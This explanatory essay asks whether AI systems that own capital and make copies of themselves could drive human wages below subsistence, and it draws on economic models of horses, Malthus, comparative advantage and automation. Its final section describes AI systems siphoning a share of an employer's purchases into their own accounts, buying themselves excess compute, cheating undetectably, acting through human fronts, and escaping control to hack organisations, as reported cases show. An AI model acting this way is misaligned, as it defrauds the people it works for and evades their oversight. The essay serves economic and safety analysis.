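# Whether AI systems that own capital and create more AI systems could crowd out human economic survival

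## The question and the terms it needs

Economists who ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could leave people without a living often begin with the horse. After horses had ploughed and hauled for centuries, tractors, cars and trucks did the same work at lower cost. Demand for horses' labour collapsed, and they owned nothing they could live on instead. Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's role in farming had. The question today goes further by asking whether humans could still afford to live if machines could do all paid work and some AI systems held wealth and spent it on making more AI systems.

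### What happened to the horse

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the telegraph and the railway took over work that horses had done. The number later fell, to three million by 1960.

*Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay that defends Leontief's comparison, explains why horse employment grew for so long. A horse towing a barge could move about fifty times as much as a horse pulling a cart, but canals made transport so cheap that people shipped far more goods. Railways ruined the coach services that competed with them directly. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one in 1833. But passengers and freight still had to reach the station, and the number of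 horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine was different because engineers kept improving it until it could do nearly everything a working horse did, though this took decades. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

Some economists reply that a worker always keeps a comparative advantage, meaning some task at which he is least bad relative to the machine. The same essay uses a worked example to show why this did not save the horse. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of haulage and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If upkeep were free, a farmer with one of each would have the horse plough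 one acre, which would free the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But the horse has to eat, and if those 10 ton-miles earn less than its daily keep, the farmer is better off without it. An article for the World Economic Forum (2015) makes the same point, that at the margin the horse was not worth its feed and care.

The cost of keeping the horse is an example of *subsistence cost*, the amount one human or AI system must spend in a year to keep going. For a person, this covers food, shelter, heating and medicine, and for an AI system, it covers electricity and the upkeep of chips. Subsistence cost limits how far wages can be cut. Leontief observed that a farmer could not stop tractors from replacing his horses by feeding the horses fewer oats.

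*What about the horses*, an essay that disputes the comparison between horses and people, argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, better at every task by about the same margin, and that horses cannot use technology or capital to make themselves more productive. A reader commenting on the essay doubted the first claim and thought mass production mattered more, since raising a new human worker takes about twenty years and starting a new AI worker takes about twenty minutes. The comparison's defender conceded a further difficulty when a reader pressed him. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors had replaced the animals that ate it, yet cheap feed did not keep horses in work. His best guess was that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time had not become cheaper. AI might lower the cost of what people need much more broadly than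 the tractor lowered the cost of what horses needed, and to that extent the horse is a poor guide.

Leontief wrote in 1982 of unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next. *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), on the economics blog Conversable Economist, points out that the American rate has since spent several long periods at 5.5 per cent or below. Leontief's timing was wrong, but a failed forecast about the 1980s does not settle what happens when a machine can replace a worker in every task, because machines could not do that then.

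### Whether ownership is enough

Leontief did not think people were helpless. He wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that "human beings are not horses" and that they can reason and vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can also revolt and own capital.

Leontief used the example of a prosperous Iowa farm to show how people can gain from automation by owning the machines. In the 1930s the whole family worked from early morning until late at night, and its income was in effect a wage for a 75- or 80-hour week. Fifty years later machines did most of the work. The family's labour was worth little more than before, perhaps less, but the family lived much better because it owned the machines and collected what they earned. Conversable Economist, a blog that reprints the example, objects that Leontief looked only at the family that stayed. Agriculture employed 25 to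 30 per cent of American workers at the start of that half-century and 2 or 3 per cent at the end, so most of the neighbours had left farming. They could look for wages elsewhere, but under full automation there would be no other paid work to find. Most people are in the neighbours' position. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of all wealth.

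People who own a great deal of capital may not be safe either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humanity with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled the political system, so they should have been in the best position to profit from factories and railways. Within one or two centuries they were minor players, because most of the new wealth arose in new industries that they did not own. But they lost their dominance without going hungry, so an argument about human survival also has to show how losing dominance would leave people unable to survive.

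### Four kinds of income

A person can live on four kinds of income. Wages pay for work. A return on capital is income from owning things that people can build, such as machinery, or a stake in a company that uses them. *Rent*, in the economist's sense, is income from owning something whose supply nobody can increase, such as land. Transfers are payments for neither work nor the use of property, such as state pensions, unemployment benefit, charity and support from relatives. The Iowa family earned wages for its hours, a return on its tractor and rent on its fields, and any farm subsidy would have been a transfer.

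Full automation directly threatens wages. They are most people's main source of income, as the economist Anton Korinek notes in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes labour's share of income in industrial countries as long stable, and treats its possible collapse as one of the things that would make AI transformative. Returns on capital and rents would survive and could grow very large, but only owners receive them. In Nick Bostrom's view, as summarised in *Superintelligence 17*, a guide to his book *Superintelligence*, capital in such an economy earns all the income, the humans who own some become very rich, and the rest depend on redistribution or charity. Full automation also indirectly threatens government transfers, since governments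 now raise most of their revenue by taxing labour. Leontief argued that if people suddenly found themselves back in Eden, where everything came without work, nobody would receive a wage, and "everyone would starve in Paradise" until someone devised a new way to distribute income.

### What can be made more of, and what cannot

Economists call the inputs to production *factors*. A *reproducible factor* is one that producers can make in any quantity at a cost, such as delivery vans, which factories build more of when they are scarce and profitable. A *fixed factor* is one whose total supply nobody can increase, such as building plots on a town's main square. Korinek classes computing power and robots as reproducible, and land, raw materials and perhaps energy as fixed. Energy is a doubtful case because people can build more power stations, but only as far as land, fuel and sunlight allow.

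The distinction matters because scarcity makes things valuable. In Korinek's account of economic history, land limited production before the Industrial Revolution. Populations grew until the land could feed no more people, so labour was abundant and cheap. Afterwards, machines multiplied faster than people, and the scarcity of workers raised living standards in the advanced economies about twentyfold. AI could make labour reproducible again, this time by building more server farms and robots, which would end the scarcity that made human work valuable.

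The effect of accumulation on incomes also depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are *gross substitutes* if accumulating one raises its share of income. As a supermarket installs more self-service tills, for example, a growing part of its checkout spending goes to machines rather than cashiers. Two inputs are *gross complements* if accumulating one lowers its share. A haulage firm with ten drivers gains little from a twentieth lorry because nobody can drive it, and as lorries become plentiful, the drivers can claim more of the firm's income. Similarly, if machines and land are gross complements, an economy full of cheap machines might end up paying most of its income to landowners. Both definitions concern shares of income, so a worker whose share is shrinking can still earn a rising wage if output grows fast enough.

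### Share and level

The *human share* is the fraction of all wealth or income that humans hold. The *human level* is the amount they can consume in absolute terms. The two can move in opposite directions:

- Before: total income is 100 and humans receive 60. Their share is 60 per cent and their level is 60.
- After: total income is 10,000 and humans receive 600. Their share is 6 per cent and their level is 600.

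Humans could become ten times as rich even as their share of total wealth falls by nine tenths. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* treats an outcome of this kind as quite possible, where almost all humans live in great abundance while their share shrinks towards zero.

However, the second line shows a tenfold gain only if an income of 600 buys ten times as much food, shelter and heat as before. If those things come to cost twenty times as much, 600 buys what 30 once did, and humans are half as well off as when they started. Korinek thinks a shift in that direction is plausible. In a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he expects wages to fall faster than the price of energy, and food takes a lot of energy to produce. A falling share does no material harm by itself, but it becomes dangerous if those who hold the rest of the wealth want the same scarce things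 that humans need and can outbid them, or if wealth gives them the power to take those things without paying.

### The argument as a chain

The case for thinking that AI could crowd humans out runs through six steps.

1. AI systems, with robots, can do all the work that people are paid to do.
2. Another copy of an AI system costs little to make and run.
3. Some AI systems come to hold wealth.
4. They reinvest it in more AI systems.
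5. The human share of wealth falls.
6. What humans need becomes unaffordable, or someone takes it from them.

Every step can fail. Machines may never do all paid work, because people want some services from other people, such as the coaches, therapists and favourite barmen that Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention. Korinek estimates in his lecture that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely cognitive, so even a brilliant AI would need many robots to do the rest. Copies may stay expensive if chips or electricity remain expensive.

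*Machine capital* means computers, robots and the AI that runs on them, treated as equipment that can do the work of people. *AI-owned capital* means capital whose income an AI system itself controls, in law or in practice. An economy could have a vast amount of machine capital and no AI-owned capital. The 2024 essay on capital ownership, though pessimistic, argues that there is little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that act independently of human wishes, and that such systems would instead come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. An AI system that did own wealth might spend it on something other than copies, and humans who saved and invested as successfully as the AI systems did would keep their share.

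The last step is the least certain. According to the same essay, it depends on how fiercely AI systems compete with one another and how much the resources they want overlap with those humans want. AI systems might find it easier to expand somewhere else than to price people out of energy.

If no AI system ever owns anything, humanity as a whole keeps all the wealth, but a person without property can still be outbid for land and energy by a human who owns a million machines. The Darden School of Business reports that Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered a related case, in which the richest people buy technology that raises their own intelligence far above the ordinary. Everyone else then falls behind them, much as people would fall behind autonomous machines.

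### Humans and machines treated alike

Ordinary economics has no place for an AI system that earns and spends on its own account. Korinek explained in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) that economics usually treats humans as agents that consume, supply labour and have preferences, and machines as objects that absorb investment, supply capital services and behave as technology determines. He proposed describing both instead as entities that absorb resources, supply services and multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School, and the economic function is the same. The proposal makes no claim about machine minds, because absorbing resources does not require consciousness or a soul, as he remarked in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018).

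In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) took Leontief's horses as his first example of two kinds of entity that lived in symbiosis until one no longer needed the other. To loosen the usual intuitions, he imagined a visitor from another galaxy who sees people and machines busy with one another and cannot tell which are in charge. He also used the American national accounts to compare how much humans and machines absorb. In 2018, human consumption made up 68 per cent of domestic spending, while investment, which he counted as absorption by machines, made up 18 per cent. He thought the figure for machines was far too low, because firms record much of their spending on computer systems as running costs. It is also too high in one respect, since investment in the national accounts includes new houses.

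On the symmetric view, machines absorb resources too, so their spending can take the place of human spending. This removes the common reassurance that an economy cannot do without human customers. Leontief relied on that reassurance in his 1982 *Scientific American* article, *The Distribution of Work and Income*, whose standfirst warns that an economy can suffer from the lost purchasing power of displaced workers. Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines" is possible, and he built a formal model in which human survival depends on who owns the scarce resources.

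Treating the two alike blurs who makes the decisions. A server farm uses electricity today because a company's managers expect to profit from running it, and those managers decide whether to build another. Korinek's more recent slides, *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2026), allow for this by placing AI on a path from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. But machines can multiply at any point on that path, whoever decides to build them, as long as an additional machine earns more than it costs.

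## When it pays to create another AI, and what that does to wages

A company can profit by starting another copy of an AI system as long as the copy will earn more in a year than it costs to run. This is the *copying condition*. Each new copy competes with those already at work, so it earns a little less than the one before, and copying stops being profitable when the newest copy earns only its running cost. From then on, no employer has a reason to pay a human more than that cost for the same work.

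### What a copy costs and what it earns

Suppose the hardware for one AI worker costs $20,000 and lasts four years, the buyer borrows the money at 10 per cent interest, and electricity comes to $1,000 a year. Dividing the price by four gives $5,000 a year, but this leaves out the interest. The level yearly payment that clears the loan is

20,000 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁴) ≈ $6,300

and with electricity the copy costs about $7,300 a year.

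Suppose a million people do this kind of work for $50,000 a year each. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in the number of workers, human or AI, cuts what one more worker can earn by 60 per cent, because the stock of buildings and equipment stays the same.

| Workers, human and AI | Yearly earnings of one more worker | Yearly profit on one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50,000 | $42,700 |
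| 10 million | $19,900 | $12,600 |
| 50 million | $10,500 | $3,200 |
| 100 million | $7,900 | $600 |
| 123 million | $7,300 | 0 |

Copying continues until there are about 122 million AI workers alongside the original million people. A person who wants to keep the job must then accept a wage of $7,300. The wage may fall lower, because a copy that runs day and night does the work of about four people on 40-hour weeks, so each person could earn only about $1,800.

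The result depends heavily on the price of hardware. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, puts the price of one Nvidia Blackwell GB200, then among the most advanced AI chips, at about $60,000. If one AI worker needed one such chip, it would cost about $20,000 a year by the same calculation. But Korinek attributes part of the chip's price to limited manufacturing capacity and expects the same computing power to become much cheaper within a few years. If the hardware in the earlier example halved in price every two years, the limit on the human wage would fall from $7,300 to about $2,600 in four years.

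The example also assumes competition. A single company that controlled every copy would stop making more well before 123 million workers, because each extra copy would lower what the company could charge for all the others.

### Malthus with machines in place of births

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that wages could not stay above subsistence for long. When wages rose, more children survived, and the larger workforce pushed wages back down. The copying condition follows the same logic, with new AI systems in place of children.

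Korinek shows the parallel by writing a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs, for each of three ages:

- Before the Industrial Revolution: Y = A · F(T, L)
- In the industrial age: Y = A · F(K, L)
- After artificial general intelligence: Y = A · F(K, L + M)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, T is land, L is human labour, K is ordinary capital such as factories, and M is machines that can do human work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, and Korinek assumes that capable robots follow soon after. The plus sign in the last formula means that machines and people are interchangeable, so a million extra machines affect wages just as a million extra workers would.

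Machines change the level at which wages stop falling. In Malthus's model, if wages fell below what a person needs to survive, some workers died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered to that level. If AI copies can replace the workers who die, wages can stay below human subsistence indefinitely. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect wages to fall towards machine subsistence as natural resources become scarce, and warn that this may be too little for humans. It may also be too little for older digital minds, which do less work with the same hardware.

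Copying an AI is also much faster than raising a child. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. If every child survived and had a family of the same size at 25, such a community would double about every eleven or twelve years. AI workers need no upbringing, so they can multiply as fast as factories can build hardware.

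Malthus's forecast failed for the industrial countries because technology improved faster than population grew, and birth rates later fell as people grew richer. Hanson's paper gives a reason to doubt that similar restraint in reproduction would protect wages from machines. He imagined that engineers would learn to copy human brains into software before they could write a human-level AI from scratch. He called these copied minds *uploads*, and later *ems*.

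In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. The copy would start with no possessions but could practise law at once. The original might agree if the copy could earn enough in fees for a life it considered worth living. If fees were well above that level, the copy could even start in debt for its hardware and repay it from its earnings. An upload who reasons this way keeps making copies until fees fall to the lowest income she would accept. A few willing uploads are enough for this to happen, even if most refuse, provided the willing ones cannot agree to keep fees high. Many lawyers would lose their work even as the number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of those still practising would be copies of one person.

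Hanson later told Gizmodo that the resulting wage is the sum of the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever it takes to bring a second productive em into competition for the job. If training costs $500 million and is spread over ten million copies, each copy has to recover only $50.

Hanson also described things that would slow the process. Workplaces take time to absorb newcomers, who learn most jobs by watching colleagues. A large family of identical copies may lack the variety of thought that creative trades need, and uploads without good bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors'. He expected total wealth to rise as wages fell, so people who had invested in the right firms could stop working and still grow richer. An economist writing on Econlib reported that he and Hanson had nearly agreed that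 wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, but that humans would still consume well above that level, which would require income other than wages.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on worlds where no single agent takes control. According to *Superintelligence 17*, the argument assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. In a passage reprinted by the blog Afflictor, Bostrom accepts that machinery has mostly complemented human labour and raised wages, but points out that this can change, as it did for horses. Once demand for human labour falls far enough, he writes, workers face starvation as well as pay cuts.

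Bostrom's main exception is work that customers prefer a human to do. Horses survive today chiefly because people enjoy riding and racing them, but he adds that no complete substitute for a horse exists. If someone built a cheap mechanical horse with the same shape, feel, smell and behaviour, demand for real ones would probably fall further. Demand for human musicians might also fall if engineers could build performers that experienced the music as a person does.

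### How far wages could fall

Matthew Barnett puts the argument into a standard economic model in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for a research organisation that studies trends in AI. His starting point is a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output is a product of powers of the inputs:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

L now counts human and AI workers together, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

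wage = a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ

Since a is below 1, the wage falls when L grows and everything else stays the same. The earlier table uses this formula with a = 0.6. By its last row, output has grown about eighteenfold, while the million humans' total pay has dropped from $50 billion to $7.3 billion.

Barnett argues that this could happen quickly, because computing power is easier to expand than much of the capital that workers use. The world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge undertaking. But he calls this version of the argument imprecise and potentially misleading. AI workers could also build railways and factories, which raises K, and do research, which raises A.

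He therefore asks what happens when labour and capital grow together. If a and b add up to exactly 1, doubling both doubles output and leaves the wage unchanged. Barnett explains this by imagining a second Earth identical to the first, which would double the world's output without making anyone on either planet poorer. But nobody can build a second Earth. He therefore adds land, or any other fixed factor, which he writes as W:

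Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

If labor (L) and capital (K) both grow x-fold while land stays the same, the wage is multiplied by x⁻ᶜ, so it falls unless technology improves.

How fast the wage falls depends on c, the share of income that goes to the fixed factor. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in workers and capital halves the wage, and one doubling of productivity would reverse that. With productivity unchanged, workers and capital would have to grow about 230-million-fold to bring a $50,000 wage down to $7,300 if c is 0.1, but only about 600-fold if c is 0.3. Barnett gives no estimate of c. The Cobb-Douglas formula keeps c constant however many machines there are. If land and machines are gross complements, c rises instead, and wages fall sooner than in these calculations.

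Technological progress can offset the shortage of land, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks it could keep wages up for many years after AGI, but not forever, because physics limits how productive an economy can become. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, adding more AI workers pushes wages down towards the cost of running an AI. He expects this cost to be below that of human subsistence, even if the hardware is no more energy-efficient than a brain, because people tire, lose concentration and forget.

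Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125. These odds do not come from the model. A limit that binds within 30,000 years means that wages cannot rise forever, but it is little help in predicting the next hundred years, when productivity growing at 1 per cent a year would not even triple. His dates depend on how quickly AI workers multiply and how soon innovation slows, and he does not estimate either.

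He also says wages might hold up because governments might protect human workers by law, customers might prefer them, and people might hesitate to trust AI systems with management and government. He is broadly optimistic about human welfare because people could live on investments, public support or charity, but he does not rule out that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

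### What comparative advantage promises

The usual reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)*, a forum essay, argues that as long as everyone respects property rights, humans will be much richer in a world of highly competitive AI than they are today. It also argues that voluntary trade would make people better off than they are now even if AI systems owned all the capital.

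In *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, James Pethokoukis (2022) asked Korinek why machines should ever replace human labour, given that rich countries still gain from trading with much less productive ones. Korinek agreed that both sides can gain from such trade. But trade theory does not guarantee terms good enough for each side to make a living.

The AI worker from the earlier example shows how both can be true. Suppose this worker, which costs about $20 a day, can write 20 reports or answer 40 letters in a day, while a human can write one report or answer four letters. Competition among copies of the AI brings the price down to $1 for a report and 50 cents for a letter. To answer a letter, the human gives up a quarter of a report and the AI gives up half a report, so the human has the comparative advantage in letters. By specialising in them he earns $2 a day instead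 of $1, but like the horse, he still earns less than he needs to live on. Barnett observes in his piece for Epoch AI that anyone can find a job if they accept a low enough wage.

The theory compares trading only with not trading, so people can gain from every trade they make and still end up poorer than they were before AI, because the price of what they sell has fallen. In his 2024 paper, Korinek describes this as a worsening of their terms of trade, the amount they can buy with what they produce.

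The objection has some force. If AI offered people worse terms than they used to get from one another, they could in principle keep trading among themselves, provided they still had the land, energy and tools they used before. A group that owned its farms and power stations could do this, but not a tenant whose landlord can let the same field for a server farm.

Comparative advantage protects wages better when AI workers are scarce. If there were only a thousand of them, their owners would use them for the most valuable work and pay people well to do the rest. An AI worker that could earn $200,000 a year designing drugs would be an expensive replacement for a clerk. Copying weakens this protection by adding AI workers until even the clerk's job is worth giving to one. How much protection remains depends on whether chips and electricity stay scarce enough to keep computing power expensive.

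### When some tasks still need people

Wages could instead rise as machines multiply if production requires a task that only people can perform, which economists call a *bottleneck*. Suppose every new building needs a human inspector, while machines do all the design and construction. With few machines, inspectors spend much of their time waiting, but as machines multiply, builders finish more buildings than inspectors can visit and bid up inspectors' pay. Their pay stays high until the law allows a machine to inspect buildings, and then it falls to the cost of that machine.

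*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this process by dividing work into small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. As technology advances, machines can take over more complex tasks. The tasks are gross complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others. People can perform every task, but capital can perform only those that have been automated.

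Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The right-hand side grows as automation advances. With equal amounts of capital and labour, workers lose their advantage when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, they keep it until machines can do ten elevenths. In one example of this second kind, where the tasks are strong complements, wages climb until machines can do more than four fifths of tasks and then drop by about 85 per cent, back to where they started. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that workers are safe, because in this example they rise until shortly before the collapse.

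Capital accumulation works in the other direction, since more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise about 2 per cent a year, roughly in line with output |
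| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with an endless remainder of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Their formulas also show that, if some tasks always remain for people, moderate automation can raise wages but very fast automation makes them collapse. With the values used in the simulations, wages grow at twice the rate at which human-only tasks disappear, as long as that rate is no more than 9 per cent a year. Above 9 per cent, faster automation slows wage growth because capital doesn't accumulate quickly enough, and above 18 per cent wages collapse. The exact thresholds depend on the assumed saving and productivity.

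With the same values, the "collapse" is a one-time drop in real wages, which settle at a little over a third of their starting level after full automation. Someone who earned $50,000 would then earn about $18,000, a severe loss but still well above subsistence in most of the world. Because wages stay flat while output grows 18 per cent a year, doubling about every four years, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

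The outlook is worse when Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor such as minerals. If that factor receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even in the business-as-usual scenario. Each additional machine has fewer minerals to work with and earns less, so investors eventually stop adding machines. Automation continues and outpaces investment, however many tasks remain for people.

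But this version holds general technology constant. If machines can also automate research, technological progress speeds up and raises the returns to every input, including labour. The paper's fixed-factor result assumes that innovation cannot make up for scarce resources, while this one assumes that it can. Barnett's long-run pessimism and short-run optimism rested on the same opposing assumptions.

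Some tasks may also stay human because people want them to. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests and judges, could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Korinek adds childcare workers, athletes and dancers. He expects many other protections to be temporary, including licensing laws, distrust of machines and experienced workers' unwritten knowledge. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, is more hopeful. He thinks that people who work well with smart machines will become extremely rich and will employ others as motivators, companions and personal servants.

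Some work can stay human without being a bottleneck. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, separates bottleneck work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work, which is not. He assumes AGI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. As computing power grows, AGI takes over all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. A country could become far richer without more string quartets, so its musicians might keep their jobs but lack the building inspectors' bargaining power.

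In the long run, wages in his model approach the amount that the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work could earn elsewhere. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading his paper as a formal version of the argument that even a superintelligence would gain from trading with people, because its time has other uses.

In Restrepo's model, output eventually becomes proportional to computing power plus human labour, with labour measured by the computing power needed to replace it. If the two are equal at first, workers receive half of all income. If computing power then grows 99-fold and labour stays the same, workers receive 1 per cent, but each still earns the same wage. Average pay after AGI is higher in this model than in an economy where computers do none of the work, though people whose skills have lost their value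 could earn less.

Korinek and Suh reach a bleaker result than Restrepo because workers in their model start out scarce relative to capital, and full automation removes that advantage. Restrepo's steady wage also depends on output growing in proportion to computing power. If land or energy runs short, each additional computer adds less output than the one before, and the wage falls too.

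## How an AI system could come to own wealth

If companies keep adding AI workers until the newest one earns only what it costs to run, the AI systems have nothing left to save. Legal freedom alone would not change this. In Korinek's 2018 model, machines that collect their own wages but own nothing else spend all their income on upkeep. He calls them "emancipated but broke". Humans in the model are exactly as well off as if they owned the machines, because in both cases they receive all the rent on land and other fixed factors.

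An AI system can build up wealth only if it takes in more than it costs to run and controls the surplus. It might have a surplus because it started with property, owns something scarce, stays ahead of its rivals, or diverts income from the people it works for.

### Where a surplus could come from

An AI worker's running cost already includes a payment to the owner of its hardware. The AI worker in the earlier example cost about $7,300 a year, of which about $1,300 on average was interest on its $20,000 of hardware. If it had owned the hardware from the start, it could have sold its work at the same price, paid for electricity, set aside $5,000 a year for new chips and kept the $1,300. Competition between copies does not remove this income, because nobody would buy hardware without expecting a return on it.

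Somebody still has to provide the first $20,000. A person could give it to the AI system, or a company could supply it as starting capital. Borrowing is harder because, as Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy*, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) have no assets to offer a lender as security. Xu proposes that they pledge their reputation instead, in the form of a public record of past work that a default would damage. This is weak security because a lender cannot sell a borrower's reputation to recover the loan.

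Owning a fixed factor would give an AI system a more durable surplus. Korinek's simplified model shows why:

Y = Tᵅ · (Aₕ · Lₕ + Aₘ · Lₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

Y is output, T is the fixed factor, such as land, Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ measure how productive each is. In a competitive market, the owners of T receive the fraction α of all income. If α is 0.2 and output is $1 trillion, humans and machines together earn $800 billion in wages, and the owners of T receive $200 billion in rent. AI systems that owned a quarter of T would receive $50 billion in rent on top of their wages. Making more copies would cut their wages but raise output and therefore rent. But the AI systems would first need money to buy the land, so rent better explains how they could stay rich than how they could become rich.

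An AI system that is more skilled than its rivals could earn that money. The AI worker that sold 20 reports a day for $1 each only covered its cost of $20 a day. A better system that writes 25 reports at the same cost makes a profit of $5 a day, or about $1,800 a year. The profit lasts until rivals catch up or enough copies of the better system are running to push the price of a report down to 80 cents. The company that trained the system normally decides how many copies to run and collects the profit.

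In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give reasons to expect large profits of this kind. Training a leading model costs so much that a handful of firms dominate the market, and a firm can spread a finished model almost instantly across all the hardware available. But in their model, the share of income that goes to AI software may rise sharply for a time and then fall towards zero. Once capable software is abundant, computers and robots are scarce by comparison, and their owners collect nearly all the income. An AI system with a temporary lead would therefore stay wealthy only if it could use its early earnings to buy hardware or other property.

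The remaining source is an *agency rent*, which is income that someone acting for others can keep because they cannot watch everything he does, such as the gifts a purchasing manager takes from suppliers. Korinek gives agency rents as a reason sufficiently intelligent machines might end up with more than their running costs. If an AI system handled $10 million of purchases a year and sent 0.5 per cent to an account it controlled, it would gain $50,000, nearly seven times what the AI worker in the earlier example cost to run. It might also use its employer's budget to buy itself more computing power than the job needed.

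*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains why owners might struggle to stop an AI system from acquiring wealth for itself. A developer trains an AI system by rewarding certain behaviour, but cannot specify the right behaviour for every situation, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers everything. The developer therefore cannot be sure what goal the system is pursuing. AI agents may also be able to cheat in ways that humans cannot detect. But developers can try to design agents that do not want to shirk, which is impossible with human employees, and AI systems may be better than people at monitoring one another. Agency rents, the gains that agents capture because their employers cannot fully control them, could therefore be smaller in companies run by AI systems than in those run by people.

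### Corporations as an early case

Korinek suggests that high-tech corporations are forerunners of AI systems that own wealth. These corporations absorb many resources to maintain and improve themselves, and they accumulate wealth while their shareholders have very limited control. He reads the rise in saving by information technology companies as a sign of agency rents, since money that could have gone to shareholders stays inside the firm.

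The comparison shows that a non-human owner can accumulate great wealth. It is less convincing evidence that humans lose the benefit. When a company keeps $1 billion of profit, its shares usually become more valuable, and shareholders can sell them. Shareholders lose out if the managers waste the money or never pay it out. Companies also save for ordinary reasons, such as to build a factory, so high saving is weak evidence of an agency rent.

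People also still run these corporations. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that fines and prosecutions influence a corporation through the people inside it, who fear prison, lawsuits and angry shareholders. If an AI system replaced those people, the company could continue to hold property without this restraint.

### How control could pass to an AI system

Growiec and colleagues describe three ways AI systems could gain control of the income they produce. Human managers might hand it over under competitive pressure, the law might grant it, or AI systems might take it.

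Managers could give AI systems control of a company's money without intending to make those systems wealthy. Suppose two online retailers use AI systems to recommend prices, and one stops requiring a manager to approve each change. If that retailer then adjusts its prices faster and wins customers, the other has a reason to do the same. Similar pressure could later lead both firms to let their AI systems choose which warehouses to build and how much profit to reinvest. Shareholders would still legally own both firms, but the AI systems would decide how to spend the companies' money.

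The law could give an AI system control of wealth by making it a legal person, able to own property and sign contracts, or by authorising it to make agreements on behalf of its parent company. AI systems could also act without legal authority. Growiec and colleagues mention AI systems that work entirely outside the law and human "puppets", who might hold the accounts and sign the papers while an AI system made the decisions.

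AI agents have already gained access to computer systems without permission. *« Aucun humain aux commandes »*, a French article mainly about AI-run companies, mentions reports of agents that escaped control and hacked organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Britain's AI Security Institute has also found that leading models are getting better at the skills an AI system would need to copy itself onto other computers. But access to someone else's computers is a poor form of wealth, because the owner can shut the intruder out after discovering it. To gain a lasting income, an AI system would have to turn what it takes into property that other people accept as its own.

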